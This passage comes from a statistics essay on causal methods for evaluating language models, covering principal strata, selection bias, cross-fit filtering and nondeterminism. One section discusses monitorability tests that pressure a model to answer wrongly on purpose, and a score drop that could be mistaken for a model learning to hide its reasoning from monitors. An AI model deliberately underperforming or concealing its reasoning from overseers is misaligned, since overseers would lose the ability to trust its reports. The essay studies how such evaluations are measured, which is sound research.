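Stensrud and colleagues applied their approach to a trial of 487 men with prostate cancer. One group received docetaxel with estramustine, and the other received mitoxantrone with prednisone. After a year, 79% of the first group and 72% of the second were alive. Quality of life among survivors had fallen by an average of 4.4 points in the first group and 9.1 in the second, but those averages describe different sets of men. Stensrud and colleagues therefore asked what would happen if everyone took docetaxel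 with either estramustine or prednisone, assuming that neither of those two drugs affects survival. Nobody had run that trial, so they estimated its result from the existing one, under further assumptions that included no unmeasured factor influencing both survival and quality of life. The estimated fall was 4.4 points with estramustine and between 5.5 and 6.1 with prednisone, a difference that chance could explain.

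A separable effect equals the survivor effect if two more conditions hold. The revision must never cause a failure that the old prompt would have avoided (monotonicity), and the part of the revision that affects failure must affect concealment only through failure. Both hold in the prompt example, so the 40-point fall on the 200 stubborn tasks is also the survivor effect of the whole revision. Stensrud and colleagues doubt that monotonicity holds in the cancer trial, because tumours differ and each drug may save some men whom the other would not.

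They also make the stronger claim that if investigators cannot describe parts that satisfy isolation, it is unclear what any effect of the treatment "apart from its effect on death", including the survivor effect, would mean in practice. Prompts usually meet this requirement easily, because a researcher can delete one sentence and keep another. A stage of training or a change of model is much harder to split. For those interventions, the requirement would rule out even the survivor effect, which seems too strict. Han's count of 527 stereotyped answers before safety training and 524 after it is informative even though nobody can divide the training into an answering part and a stereotyping part.

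### The dispute over principal strata

Drug regulators accept principal strata as one option among several. The ICH, an international council that writes guidelines for drug trials, covers them in its E9(R1) addendum. The council asks investigators to define their estimand, the exact effect they want to estimate, so that it reflects their question about "intercurrent events". According to ICH training material, these are events after treatment starts, such as death, that affect what a measurement means or whether it exists, and they are distinct from missing data. A patient who leaves the trial still has a quality of life, though it goes unrecorded, but a patient who dies has none. Similarly, a successful run has no concealment to measure, whereas a failed run with a lost log does.

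The guideline offers several strategies for such events. The composite strategy builds the event into the outcome, much like the joint rate. The hypothetical strategy estimates what would happen if the event did or did not occur, which resembles setting the event by experiment. The principal stratum strategy gives the survivor effect. Investigators still have to decide which events to handle in these ways. *Questions to ICH E9 WG* (2025) reports no consensus on whether to choose them by how often they happen or by how much they matter clinically.

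Defenders of the survivor effect argue that the feature is not defined in both arms for any other units. For Rubin, a causal effect has to compare both outcomes on a common set of units, and only the always-survivors have a quality of life in both arms. Stensrud and colleagues cite Rubin and VanderWeele (2011) among those who have argued that this is the only sensible causal effect in this situation. *Commentary on "Principal Stratification -- a Goal or a Tool?" by Judea Pearl* (Gilbert, Hudgens and Wolfson, 2011) defends some such effects in vaccine research as scientifically interesting in their own right.

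Panelists at the *University of Pennsylvania 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials* disagreed about principal stratification. Devan Mehrotra defended it, having used it for the primary analysis of an HIV vaccine trial. The vaccine was less likely to prevent infection, so his team looked at people who would become infected with or without it. Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen, who spoke first, had objected that nobody knows who those people are, either in the trial or in the next population.

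The most common objection to estimating an effect within a stratum is that no one can observe which units belong to it. This is a serious problem in medicine, where researchers see whether a patient survives on one treatment but not whether the same patient would have survived on the other. *Using the ICH estimand framework to improve the interpretation of treatment effects* warns that placing a patient in a stratum therefore takes assumptions that no data can test. But the objection does not apply when a model's output is deterministic and the researcher runs every item in both arms. Han turned off random sampling and gave both versions of the model the same questions, so anyone with the data can list the 564 questions in the always-selected stratum.

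Dawid and Didelez (2012), in *Imagine a Can Opener*, argue that in most applications the strata do not exist. They contrast an economist's ideally rational person, whose reaction to either treatment could be predicted by measuring their fixed preferences, with a psychologist's subjects, who often react differently from how they said they would. If chance plays a part in a person's reaction, there is no fact about which stratum that person belongs to, and so no group whose average effect anyone could estimate.

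If a model's weights, the prompt and the software settings fully determine its output, a researcher can find out the result for a task by running the model. If the model samples its outputs, a task might fail on six runs out of ten in each arm, and it then doesn't belong to any one stratum. The researcher has to define the strata some other way, for instance with a coupling, which is a rule that matches the random draws in one arm to those in the other. The result then depends partly on the rule, so this objection still largely applies to sampled outputs.

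Critics also point out that the always-selected group may be small or unusual, or may not exist. Running items in both arms shows how small and unusual the group is, though it cannot change that. Han's 564 questions are 6.9% of the total. Before safety training, the model gave a stereotyped answer to 93% of them, compared with 86% of all the questions it answered. The half-point fall therefore describes questions on which the model was unusually likely to give a stereotyped answer, and it would be risky to assume the same effect on others.

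Rerunning does least to answer the objection about decisions. Joffe (2011), in *Principal Stratification and Attribution Prohibition*, judges that the survivor effect alone has little practical value for estimating what an intervention does. One reason, given by Dawid and Didelez, is that a doctor choosing a treatment cannot tell whether the patient would survive under both treatments. Similarly, a company cannot tell whether a new task would fail under both prompts without running both. If it has to choose one prompt for all its users, the joint rate is the better guide.

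Pearl (2011), in *Principal Stratification*, separates this practical question from a scientific one. He accepts the survivor effect when the researcher wants to know about that stratum, as in censoring by death. He objects that many researchers estimate effects within strata because the framework supplies them, without explaining why the answer matters. "Frameworks should serve, not alter research questions," he writes. By that standard, there is good reason to estimate the survivor effect when studying whether safety training makes a model less candid, but not when studying how many hidden failures users will see.

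Pearl gives the example of a grandfather's income and a grandchild's education. To estimate the income's direct effect, apart from any effect through the father's education, a researcher would have to look only at families where the income made no difference to the father's education. Frangakis and Rubin accepted this kind of restriction because the studies they had in mind did not control the intermediate variable, and they preferred not to define effects by imagining that someone did.

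That reason is much weaker for language models, and so is the argument that the survivor effect is the only sensible choice. Concealment is undefined on a task that the model completes, but a researcher can often make the model fail that task and see what it reports. One advantage of the survivor effect over such a test is that it uses mistakes the model made by itself.

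## Choosing items without reusing their failures

One way to collect mistakes a model makes on its own is to run it once, keep the items it failed, and try the intervention on those. Many studies of repairs do this because a repair has nothing to fix in a run that would succeed without it.

Selecting items that failed in a baseline run is legitimate, as long as that run is not also used as the control arm. The baseline run comes before both arms of the experiment, so the intervention cannot have affected which items failed in it. An earlier failure is therefore as safe a basis for selection as an item's length. If the same run is reused as the control, the control's failure rate is 100% because every item was selected for failing in it, and any item that passes on the next try looks repaired.

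### Repairs that happen without a repair

Suppose the model fails half the time on each of 500 items and one time in ten on each of another 500. A researcher runs all 1,000 items once, keeps the failures, and reruns them with nothing changed. On average the results are:

| Items | Number | Fail in the baseline run | Of those, pass when rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail half the time | 500 | 250 | 125 |
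| Fail one time in ten | 500 | 50 | 45 |
| Total | 1,000 | 300 | 170 |

Rerunning the unchanged model "repairs" 170 of the 300 failures, or 57%. This is regression to the mean. Many of these items were selected partly because of bad luck, which does not carry over to the next run. Of the 700 items that passed the first time, 170 would now fail, so the failure rate over all 1,000 items is still 30% and the model hasn't improved.

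If p is an item's chance of failing, the share of failures that a plain rerun will appear to repair is

E[p(1 − p)] / E[p].

This is zero only if every item either always fails or always passes. Requiring more baseline failures helps less than one might expect. If the researcher keeps only items that failed three times in a row, about 63 remain. Almost all of these are from the unreliable group, and half of them will still pass on the fourth try.

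Researchers can avoid this bias by using the baseline run only to choose items, then running those items again both with and without the intervention. Suppose the intervention halves every item's chance of failing. Of the 300 items selected because they failed at baseline, 130 fail in the new control run and 65 fail with the intervention, so the intervention cuts the failure rate from 43% to 22%. A researcher who reused the baseline run as the control would report that the intervention fixed 78% of failures, although 57% of the items would have passed without it.

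Even with fresh runs, comparing concealment only among the new failures (130 in one arm and 65 in the other) can mislead, so the joint rate of failure and concealment over all 300 items is still the better measure.

Luck contributes more on some benchmarks than on others. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 536 failed runs by teams of cooperating agents on web tasks and gave three general repair methods up to three attempts at each failure. Asking the agents to reflect on their failed answer repaired 4.3% of the failures, advice from a separate critic repaired 3.7%, and restarting the task with no feedback repaired 6.9%. Reflection's 23 repairs look like an improvement over the original runs, but they are 14 fewer than restarting achieved.

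These agents had failed 536 of their 600 runs, so most of the failures were not bad luck. Their successes were much less stable. When Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each, 85 of the 162 attempts failed. They had set the model's temperature to zero, which is meant to remove random sampling, so a zero temperature alone does not make a baseline run safe to reuse.

Their own method rewinds a run to a suspicious step, adds an instruction about what seems to have gone wrong, and lets the agents continue. It repaired 20.1% of the failures in one attempt. Rewinding to a random step without the instruction repaired 3.7%, also in one attempt. This random rewind is a fairer control than the original failures, and the difference of about 16 percentage points is the combined effect of the choice of step and the instruction.

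A fresh control can also show that an effect is real but smaller than the raw success rate suggests. *Sentry* (2026) describes a tool that watches an agent and steps in when it goes wrong. The tool resolved 81.7% of 939 detected problems, but that figure has no control arm. In another test, the researchers took 200 points where the tool had offered a mild form of help and continued the run from each, both with and without the help. The agent got past the problem 60.5% of the time with help and 33.5% without, a difference of 27 percentage points.

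### What a test on failures leaves out

If researchers use fresh runs in both arms, they get a sound estimate of the intervention's effect on items that failed before. The effect on items that passed may be quite different.

An intervention that gives each of the same 1,000 items a 30% chance of failing would help the unreliable items and harm the reliable ones. Among the 300 selected items, failures would drop from 130 in the fresh control arm to 90, which looks like a useful repair. Among the other 700, failures would rise from 170 to 210, so the total would stay at 300.

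A researcher who can't afford to run everything can test a random sample of the earlier successes as well, and weight the two results by the size of each group:

overall effect = (share that failed before × effect on those items) + (share that passed before × effect on those items).

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) show how large the hidden harm can be. They trained a small model, the critic, to predict during a run whether an agent would fail. On new tasks the critic had an AUROC of 0.94, which means it gave a random step from a failed run a higher risk than a random step from a successful run about 94% of the time.

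The researchers then used the critic to interrupt the agent. When the critic estimated the chance of failure at above 60%, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning. They tried each intervention with and without a correction for the critic's overconfidence, for four versions in all. Three agents attempted three sets of tasks with and without the critic, in two or three rounds.

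On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, unaided agents succeeded 57% to 70% of the time. The best version of the critic lowered the success rate by 2.3 points for Qwen-3-8B and 25.5 points for MiniMax-M2.1, and left it unchanged for GLM-4.7. On GAIA, a harder set of general assistant tasks, every version made all three agents worse. The critic helped only on ALFWorld, a simulated household where the unaided agents nearly always failed. There the best versions added 0.5 to 2.8 points.

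An accurate forecast of failure does not show whether an interruption will prevent it. When the forecast is wrong, the interruption can cause a failure. Asked which star of *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, one agent immediately identified Laurie Metcalf. The critic interrupted, the agent began searching, the search triggered more interruptions, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. On HotPotQA, all the successes lost to interruptions were lost in the first two steps, on questions the agent would otherwise have answered correctly straight away.

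Vasudev and colleagues summarise the trade-off with three rates. Let p be the share of tasks that fail without the critic, r the share of those failures that succeed with it, and d the share of unaided successes that fail with it. Then

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d,

which is positive only when p > d / (r + d). In one round of 100 HotPotQA questions, Qwen failed 42 unaided. The critic recovered 7 of these and disrupted 11 of the 58 successes, a net loss of 4. A test on the 42 failures alone would have shown a 17% repair rate and none of the damage. For ALFWorld, a pilot on 50 tasks put r at about 12% and d at about 56%, so the critic would help only if more than 82% of tasks failed without it. About 89% did, and the full experiment showed a gain, as the formula predicted.

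The net change is sound because it covers every task in both arms. The two rates are harder to interpret because each compares single runs, so they include items whose results would have changed without the intervention. In the thousand-item example, rerunning with no intervention gives r = 57% and d = 24%. The changes in the two directions cancel exactly, but none of them comes from a repair.

This matters for the paper's estimate of how much a perfect critic could achieve. If the critic interrupted only the runs that were going to fail, Qwen's success rate on HotPotQA would rise by 7.7 points. Picking the better of two completed runs would raise it by 11. A second attempt from scratch seems to rescue more failures than an interruption does, and some of the 7.7 points may be luck. The paper's practical advice, to run a pilot on all kinds of tasks before deploying such a critic, still holds.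 Its figure of 2.8 points for ALFWorld is probably a little high, because it comes from the best of four versions, chosen and measured on the same tasks.

### Filtering items by their estimated effect

Researchers also choose items by whether the intervention works on them. The hint tests described earlier score an item only if the hint changed the model's answer. When answers vary from run to run, a single pair of runs cannot establish this, so researchers estimate the hint's effect from several runs in each arm:

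estimated effect = rate of the behaviour with the intervention − rate without it.

In the April 2026 release note *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues describe what went wrong with this filter in OpenAI's own tests. They ran each item 30 times in each arm and originally kept every item with a positive estimated effect, because their score is meaningless for items on which the intervention has no effect.

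An item with no true effect has a positive estimate almost half the time. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer in 20% of runs whether or not it sees the hint. With 30 runs per arm, the estimate will be above zero about 44% of the time, and in those cases it will average about 9 points. If 90 of 100 items are like this and the hint has a strong effect on the other 10, a filter that keeps only items with positive estimates will keep the 10 good items and about 39 with no effect, so about four-fifths of the items it keeps will have no effect.

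Fewer runs make the exaggeration worse. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) used the same rule with four runs per arm for some hints and eight for others. With four runs, the smallest possible positive estimate is 25 points, so every null item that passes the rule appears to have a large effect. The study also dropped whole test sets in which the overall effect was under 5%. This removes hints that hardly work, but it doesn't remove null items from the remaining test sets.

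An obvious improvement is to demand a statistically significant effect. Guan and colleagues consider keeping an item only if

estimated effect > 1.96 × its standard error,

where the standard error measures how much the estimate typically varies by chance. This would remove nearly all the null items, leaving perhaps two or three of the 90. But if the researcher then uses the same runs to measure the effect, the items that pass will look stronger than they are. Take an item where the hint raises the rate from 20% to 30%, a true effect of 10 points. It passes the filter about 16% of the time, and when it does, its estimated effect averages about 27 points. It could pass only when luck had inflated the estimate.

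This is the winner's curse, which affects any result chosen for being high. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, examine it in public rankings of language models. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, they estimate that luck inflated the two tied leaders' score of 79.2% by 0.9 points. Seven of the 13 rises in the top score during 2025 were smaller than that. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, find the same problem when developers try many prompts on a benchmark and report the best prompt's score on the same questions they used to choose it.

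Both papers choose on one set of tasks and measure on another. Xu and colleagues checked their correction by ranking models on half the tasks and rescoring them on the other half. Zhang and colleagues repeat such a split many times and average the results, so the result depends less on any one split. Splitting the tasks works when the researcher is choosing a model or a prompt. In the hint tests, the researcher is choosing items, and so has to split the runs of each item instead.

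Guan and colleagues call their version cross-fit filtering. It has four steps:

1. For each item, randomly assign 60% of the runs in each arm to selection and 40% to estimation. With 30 runs per arm, that is 18 and 12.
2. Using only the selection runs, keep the item if its estimated effect is more than 1.96 standard errors above zero.
3. For each item kept, calculate the score from the estimation runs, again leaving the item out if its estimated effect in those runs is not positive.
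4. Average the scores over the remaining items.

Step 2 did not use the estimation runs, so the luck that got an item through the filter does not affect its score. For the item with a true effect of 10 points, the held-out estimate averages 10 points, not 27.

Step 3 brings some of the problem back because it filters on the estimation runs. With 12 runs per arm, leaving out the cases where the estimate is zero or negative raises the average for this item from 10 points to about 21. The researchers can't drop this requirement, since the score needs a positive effect. The exaggeration matters little for items with strong effects, which rarely produce a negative estimate, and most items that survive step 2 should have strong effects. Guan and colleagues are right that their procedure is much better than the old one, but it doesn't remove all the inflation.

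The procedure also leaves fewer runs for deciding whether an item passes. If the model gives the hinted answer in about 20% of control runs, an item needs an observed effect of roughly 30 percentage points to pass with 18 runs per arm, compared with about 23 with all 30. The procedure will therefore miss most weak but real effects.

The new filter changed the interpretation of one of OpenAI's own findings. In a test that pressured a model to answer wrongly on purpose, the score had appeared to drop late in a reinforcement learning run. The average effect of the pressure had fallen towards zero over the same period, so the old filter was increasingly keeping items on which the model had made ordinary mistakes. The drop could have been misread as a sign that the model had learned to hide what it was doing. The researchers read the responses and found that many of the wrong answers were not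 the ones the prompt had suggested.

From about step 600 of training, fewer than 10% of items passed the new filter. OpenAI does not report a score when fewer than 10% of items qualify, so the later points disappeared from the graph. Guan and colleagues conclude that the drop was an artefact of selection, and the evidence supports them. But the evidence does not show that the true score stayed level, because after step 600 the model hardly ever did what the test was designed to detect, which left almost nothing to score.

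### Each model still has its own items

Cross-fitting corrects for chance in selecting items for one model. Two models can still end up with different items, because a hint may change one model's answer but not another's.

An August 2026 replication applied the filter to three open models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. It redrew each item's runs at random 100 times and filtered the items each time.

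| Question set | Model size (parameters) | Average share of items kept | Kept in all 100 draws | Kept in some draws | Never kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (90 questions) | 7 billion | 20% | 9 | 27 | 54 |
| | 14 billion | 19% | 7 | 21 | 62 |
| | 32 billion | 24% | 15 | 15 | 60 |
| GPQA (445 questions) | 7 billion | 17% | 24 | 169 | 252 |
| | 14 billion | 16% | 31 | 126 | 288 |
| | 32 billion | 16% | 26 | 130 | 289 |
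| MATH (500 questions) | 7 billion | 5% | 2 | 61 | 437 |
| | 14 billion | 3% | 4 | 35 | 461 |
| | 32 billion | 3% | 6 | 33 | 461 |

The three models kept almost the same share of GPQA questions, but this does not show that they kept the same questions, just as equal failure rates do not show that models failed the same questions. Even a single model's list changes between draws. The smallest model kept about 76 GPQA questions in a typical draw, but only 24 of them were certain to be kept. On MATH, none of the models reached the 10% that OpenAI requires for a score.

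A difference between two models' scores could therefore come from the questions, as in Young's comparison of 12 models. More runs would make each model's list more reliable without making the lists more alike.

AI developers have begun to use the filter for such comparisons. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) uses the same 18 and 12 runs and the same threshold to compare Beam with GLM-5.3-Flash. On the test that encourages deliberate wrong answers, the report gives only Beam a score, because too few questions produced the behaviour in GLM-5.3-Flash. Leaving the other score blank was right. On the tests where both models have scores, readers would still need to know how many of the qualifying questions the models shared.

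*Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial solution. It compares a model before and after training using only items that count for both versions, and gives each item the same weight in both averages. Both averages therefore cover the same items, but these may be few and unusual, like the always-selected items in Han's data. The score on each item also still depends on the runs in which the behaviour occurred, and training can change which runs those are. The paper also derives bounds for outcomes that the intervention caused.

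Fu and colleagues also warn about runs with no usable answer. Leaving these out can change the estimated effect even if the researcher applies the same rule in both arms. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer in 20 of 100 runs in each arm, but the hint makes 50 of the other 80 answers in its arm unreadable. Among usable answers, the hinted share is then 20% without the hint and 40% with it. A filter that ignores unreadable answers would measure a 20-point effect and could keep the item, even though the hint produced no additional hinted answers.

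## Running every item in both arms when outputs are fixed

If a model always gives the same output for the same input, a researcher can see both potential outcomes of an item by running it in both arms, which is impossible with a patient in a trial. Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025), in *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, did this with GPT-3.5, which played British survey respondents with and without recent price figures in the prompt. They write the effect on respondent i as

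τᵢ = g(t = 1; xᵢ) − g(t = 0; xᵢ),

where g is the model's answer, t records whether the prompt includes the price figures, and xᵢ describes the respondent. They say this frees them from the potential outcomes framework, but their formula is still a difference between potential outcomes. What has gone is the missing half of the data.

Some items will still have no feature to compare, so the researcher has to find out which items have one in both arms:

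1. Freeze the items. Before running either arm, save each item's identifier and exact text, including the order of any answer options, and fix the rule for reading answers.
2. Run both arms on every item with the same settings, and check which model is responding.
3. Build a transition table, with a row for each outcome in the control arm and a column for each outcome under the intervention. Give unreadable outputs their own row or column.
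4. Read off the four principal strata from the table.
5. Compare the feature between arms within the always-selected items.

The first two steps are easy to get wrong. Han used a setting that was meant to change the order of the answer options but instead changed which questions the software drew. About three quarters of the questions came from categories where this mattered, so two runs with different settings would not have been properly paired, and no error message would have appeared. For the bias test, Han checked the model name on the server before recording any answers. In another part of the study, on warnings to investors, Han skipped that check and could not later confirm which model had produced which responses.

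### The Korean bias test, question by question

Han's questions come from *KoBBQ* (2023), a Korean counterpart of the English benchmark *BBQ* (2021). Han ran them at zero temperature, so the model chose the most likely token at every step. In the table below, the rows show outcomes before safety training and the columns show outcomes after it.

| Before | Stereotyped after | Counter-stereotyped after | Declined after | Unreadable after | Total |
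|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped | 517 | 10 | 827 | 43 | 1,397 |
| Counter-stereotyped | 7 | 30 | 168 | 18 | 223 |
| Declined | 11 | 0 | 6,421 | 87 | 6,519 |
| Total | 535 | 40 | 7,416 | 148 | 8,139 |

The model answered 517 + 10 + 7 + 30 = 564 questions both times. Han publishes the transitions but not the stereotyped share within each stratum, so the within-stratum figures below come from adding up the cells.

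| Questions | Number | Stereotyped before | Stereotyped after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered both times | 564 | 527 (93.4%) | 524 (92.9%) |
| Answered only before | 1,056 | 870 (82.4%) | no usable answer |
| Answered only after | 11 | declined | 11 (100%) |
| All answered | 1,620 before, 575 after | 1,397 (86.2%) | 535 (93.0%) |

These counts account for the whole 6.8-point rise in the stereotyped share. Dropping the 1,056 questions that the model answered only before training raises the share from 86.2% to 93.4%, because those answers were less often stereotyped than the rest. The changes on the 564 shared questions lower it to 92.9%, and the 11 newly answered questions bring it to 93.0%. In percentage points,

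7.2 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 6.8.

The two sets of answered questions have a Jaccard index of 564/1,631, or 0.346. For comparison, Han reports 0.860 between the original model and the version trained to write in a different style, and those two models had almost identical stereotyped shares.

Han also ran a permutation test, which shuffles the labels of the two arms to estimate the gap expected if the labels made no difference. The shuffled gaps would normally centre on zero, but here they ran from 4.73 to 7.04 points because the two arms included different questions. The observed gap did not differ significantly from them (p = 0.87). Han treats the test only as a diagnostic because it assumes that the questions are independent. The transition table is stronger evidence because it shows which questions left the comparison.

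The half-point fall on the shared questions is the net result of ten answers that went from stereotyped to counter-stereotyped and seven that went the other way. If the questions were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the change would run from about −2.0 to +0.9 points, so the data provide no evidence that safety training made the answers more or less stereotyped overall.

The shared questions also leave little room for an increase. The model had already given a stereotyped answer to 527 of them, so only 37 answers could become stereotyped, and 7 did. Even if all 37 had switched, the share of stereotyped answers in this stratum would have risen by at most 6.6 percentage points.

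Methods for studies that run each item in only one arm often assume monotonicity, which here would mean that safety training never makes the model answer a question it used to decline. The 11 newly answered questions in the table violate this assumption, though they are only about one in 600 of the questions the model had declined. A researcher with only the totals from each arm could not have checked the assumption and could only have bounded the survivor effect.

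### Unreadable outputs

The answer-extraction program parsed every output from before safety training but failed on 148 from after it. The retrained model sometimes wrote a sentence instead of an option letter, and the program could not recognise a letter attached directly to Korean script. Whether an output can be parsed is therefore another post-treatment variable.

The 1,056 questions in the "answered only before" stratum include 61 whose later output was unreadable, and the model may have answered some of these. Han checked the text of all 148 unreadable outputs and found that 42 contained an answer, 34 of them stereotyped and 8 counter-stereotyped. An earlier version of the analysis had counted every unreadable output as counter-stereotyped, which was wrong for the 34 stereotyped answers.

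Han does not report which earlier answers these 42 go with, but the counts put bounds on the survivor effect. At one extreme, all eight recovered counter-stereotyped answers belong to questions that had a stereotyped answer before training, and the other recovered answers belong to questions the model had declined. The survivor effect would then be −11/572, or −1.9 points. At the other extreme, 18 of the recovered stereotyped answers belong to the 18 questions that previously had a counter-stereotyped answer, and all the other recovered answers belong to declined questions. The effect would then be +15/582, or +2.6 points. The small survivor effect could therefore be positive or negative, but neither extreme is close to the 6.8-point rise among all answers.

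Han repeated the safety training twice with different random seeds, and 7.2% and 9.3% of the outputs were unreadable, compared with 1.8% for the version in the table. At 9.3%, about 750 outputs would be unreadable, more than the 564 questions that the model answered both times here. Rerunning the original version in the same session changed its count of unreadable outputs only from 148 to 150, so the failures were mostly a stable property of each trained model. Researchers should keep the full text of every output and repair the reading program before assigning items to strata.

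### Questions that share a template

*KoBBQ* generates its 8,139 questions from 264 templates, about 31 per template, by changing details such as the groups involved. If safety training makes the model decline one question from a template, it will probably have the same effect on others with nearly the same wording, so 31 such questions provide much less evidence than 31 unrelated ones.

A standard error that ignores this will usually be too small. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared ordinary and clustered standard errors, which allow for related questions. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times as large. For a comparison in which both arms answer the same n questions, Miller's formula is equivalent to

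SE = (1/n) × √[ Σ over templates ( Σ over questions in the template (dᵢ − d̄) )² ],

where dᵢ is the difference between arms on question i and d̄ is the average difference. The formula adds up the differences within each template before squaring them. If the questions in a template all move in the same direction, their sum is large and so is the standard error. If they move independently, they partly cancel.

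Han's study shows how much this can change the conclusions. Before safety training, Han used three runs with different random seeds to train the model to write shorter, plainer responses. All three versions answered more of the ambiguous questions than the original model did, and tests that treated the questions as independent found all three increases statistically significant. Han then used a cluster bootstrap, which draws 264 templates at random with replacement, keeps all the questions from each one, recalculates the result, and repeats this 20,000 times.

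| Training run | Increase in share of questions answered (percentage points) | 95% interval, resampling templates |
|---|---|---|
| Style training, seed 1 | 1.34 | 0.27 to 2.58 |
| Style training, seed 2 | 0.46 | −0.51 to 1.44 |
| Style training, seed 3 | 0.65 | −0.42 to 1.86 |

Two of the three increases were no longer significant. A larger difference, between the style-trained models and models trained on the same prompts with unedited responses, remained significant. The style-trained models answered on average 2.34 points more of the questions (interval 1.18 to 3.60).

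For the survivor effect, each bootstrap draw should keep each item's results from both arms together and recalculate the two shares over the always-selected items in the draw. The bootstrap automatically accounts for variation in the number of these items between draws. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, can resample whole clusters this way. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) instead describes a mixed-effects model that gives each cluster its own random shift. The simplest form of this model assumes that the questions in every cluster are equally strongly related, which may not be true of templates that differ in how repetitive they are.

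The transition table does not show which templates the 17 changed answers came from, so the interval of −2.0 to +0.9 may be too narrow. In the worst case, all ten changes in one direction would come from one template and all seven in the other direction from another. The standard error would then be about 2.2 points, and the interval would be roughly −5 to +4.

### When zero temperature does not fix the output

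The design needs outputs that do not change between runs, and a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee this, as the reruns of the web agents showed. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the problem mainly to changes in server load. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round as they calculate, a different order can give a slightly different sum. This changes the model's choice of next token only when two candidates are almost equally likely, but a different token can then change all the text after it.

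Thinking Machines asked a Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at zero temperature and got 80 different responses. The responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate speed test, a version of this fix took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. vLLM, the widely used serving software that Han ran, has a similar option in beta, documented in *Batch Invariance*.

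Han's answers were at most 16 tokens long, which left little room for runs to diverge. Repeating one model's test in the same session changed the stereotyped share of all questions by 0.013 points, or about one answer. Running it on a different type of chip changed the share by 0.098 points, or about eight answers. A change of eight is negligible compared with the 862 stereotyped answers that disappeared after safety training, but it is larger than the net change of three on the shared questions. The differences between runs are net figures, so more answers may have changed in opposite directions.

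Running the control arm twice and building a transition table from the two runs measures the noise directly. Items off the diagonal changed without an intervention. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls a comparison of a model with itself a null test, and uses it to find how large a difference must be to be meaningful. If the null test changed 15 of the shared answers, Han's 17 changes would be almost no evidence about the effect of safety training.

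Even a repeatable output may depend on an arbitrary detail of the prompt. Han gave the safety-trained model 1,402 ambiguous questions with the answer options in three different orders. On 7.8% of them, the model answered under some orders and declined under others. Only 6.9% of the questions in the main test are in the always-answered stratum, so a different order could noticeably change which questions it contains. Running every order in both arms, and treating each combination of question and order as an item, would show whether the survivor effect depends on the order. All versions of a question should then stay in the same cluster.

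Small differences between runs have more time to grow in long tasks. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) tested tool-using agents in Polish, with 180 pairs of runs at zero temperature that had identical prompts, tools and step limits. The two runs produced identical text in only 100 pairs. The paired design may still work, since it only needs the selecting event and the feature to repeat, but a researcher would have to check this with a null test before assigning agent tasks to strata. By contrast, *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, treats zero temperature as close enough to deterministic because the remaining variation affects only the few items where two options are almost equally likely.

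Many commercial models don't allow this design because users can't control the temperature. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) found this restriction in 33 of 205 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 family and Anthropic's models from Opus 4.7 onwards. Even where users can set the temperature to zero, doing so may not help much to fix the outputs. Dai and Fan repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 at zero temperature to count the items in a list, near the list length where it starts to make mistakes. Its right and wrong answers matched from run to run no more often than independent random draws would.

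Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this changes the behaviour under study. Suppose a model at a normal temperature fails a task in 40% of runs with the old prompt and 10% with the new one. At zero temperature, it may succeed with both prompts. The task would then fall in the never-selected stratum of the transition table, even though users of the old prompt often see it fail.

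## Comparing arms when outputs are sampled

When a model samples its outputs, an item doesn't have a fixed result in each arm but a probability of failing, p₀ in the control arm and p₁ under the intervention. Repeated runs estimate both as precisely as the budget allows. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, suggest the same kind of resampling to find how likely a chatbot was to give a response with a particular feature.

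Repeated runs cannot show how often "the same run" fails in both arms. Suppose p₀ is 0.6 and p₁ is 0.4, and let x be the share of runs that fail in both.

| | Fails under intervention | Succeeds under intervention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails in control | x | 0.6 − x | 0.6 |
| Succeeds in control | 0.4 − x | x | 0.4 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

Any x from 0 to 0.4 fits these totals. If the two arms are independent, x is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. In general,

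max(0, p₀ + p₁ − 1) ≤ x ≤ min(p₀, p₁).

A million runs in each arm would give precise totals but leave x as uncertain as before. The survivor effect would also remain uncertain, because it concerns exactly the runs that x counts. The joint rate of failure and concealment can still be estimated, since it depends only on each arm's own runs.

Medical trials have the same gap. *WorldKernel* (2026) gives an example in which a treatment raises the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 70%. If the treatment never hurts anyone, 28.6% of the treated people who did well would have done badly without it. If each person's outcomes with and without treatment are independent, the figure is 50%. No trial of the treatment could show which of these cases is true.

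### Ways to match runs

A coupling is a rule for matching the two arms' random draws. The simplest coupling uses independent seeds, the numbers that start each arm's random number generator. The two arms' runs of the same item are then unrelated, so x equals p₀ × p₁. With shared seeds, both arms receive the same random numbers, and the result depends on how the software turns those numbers into tokens.

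One common method is the Gumbel-max construction. At each position t, the model gives every token v in its vocabulary a score, ℓ. The sampler adds random noise to each score and picks the token with the highest total:

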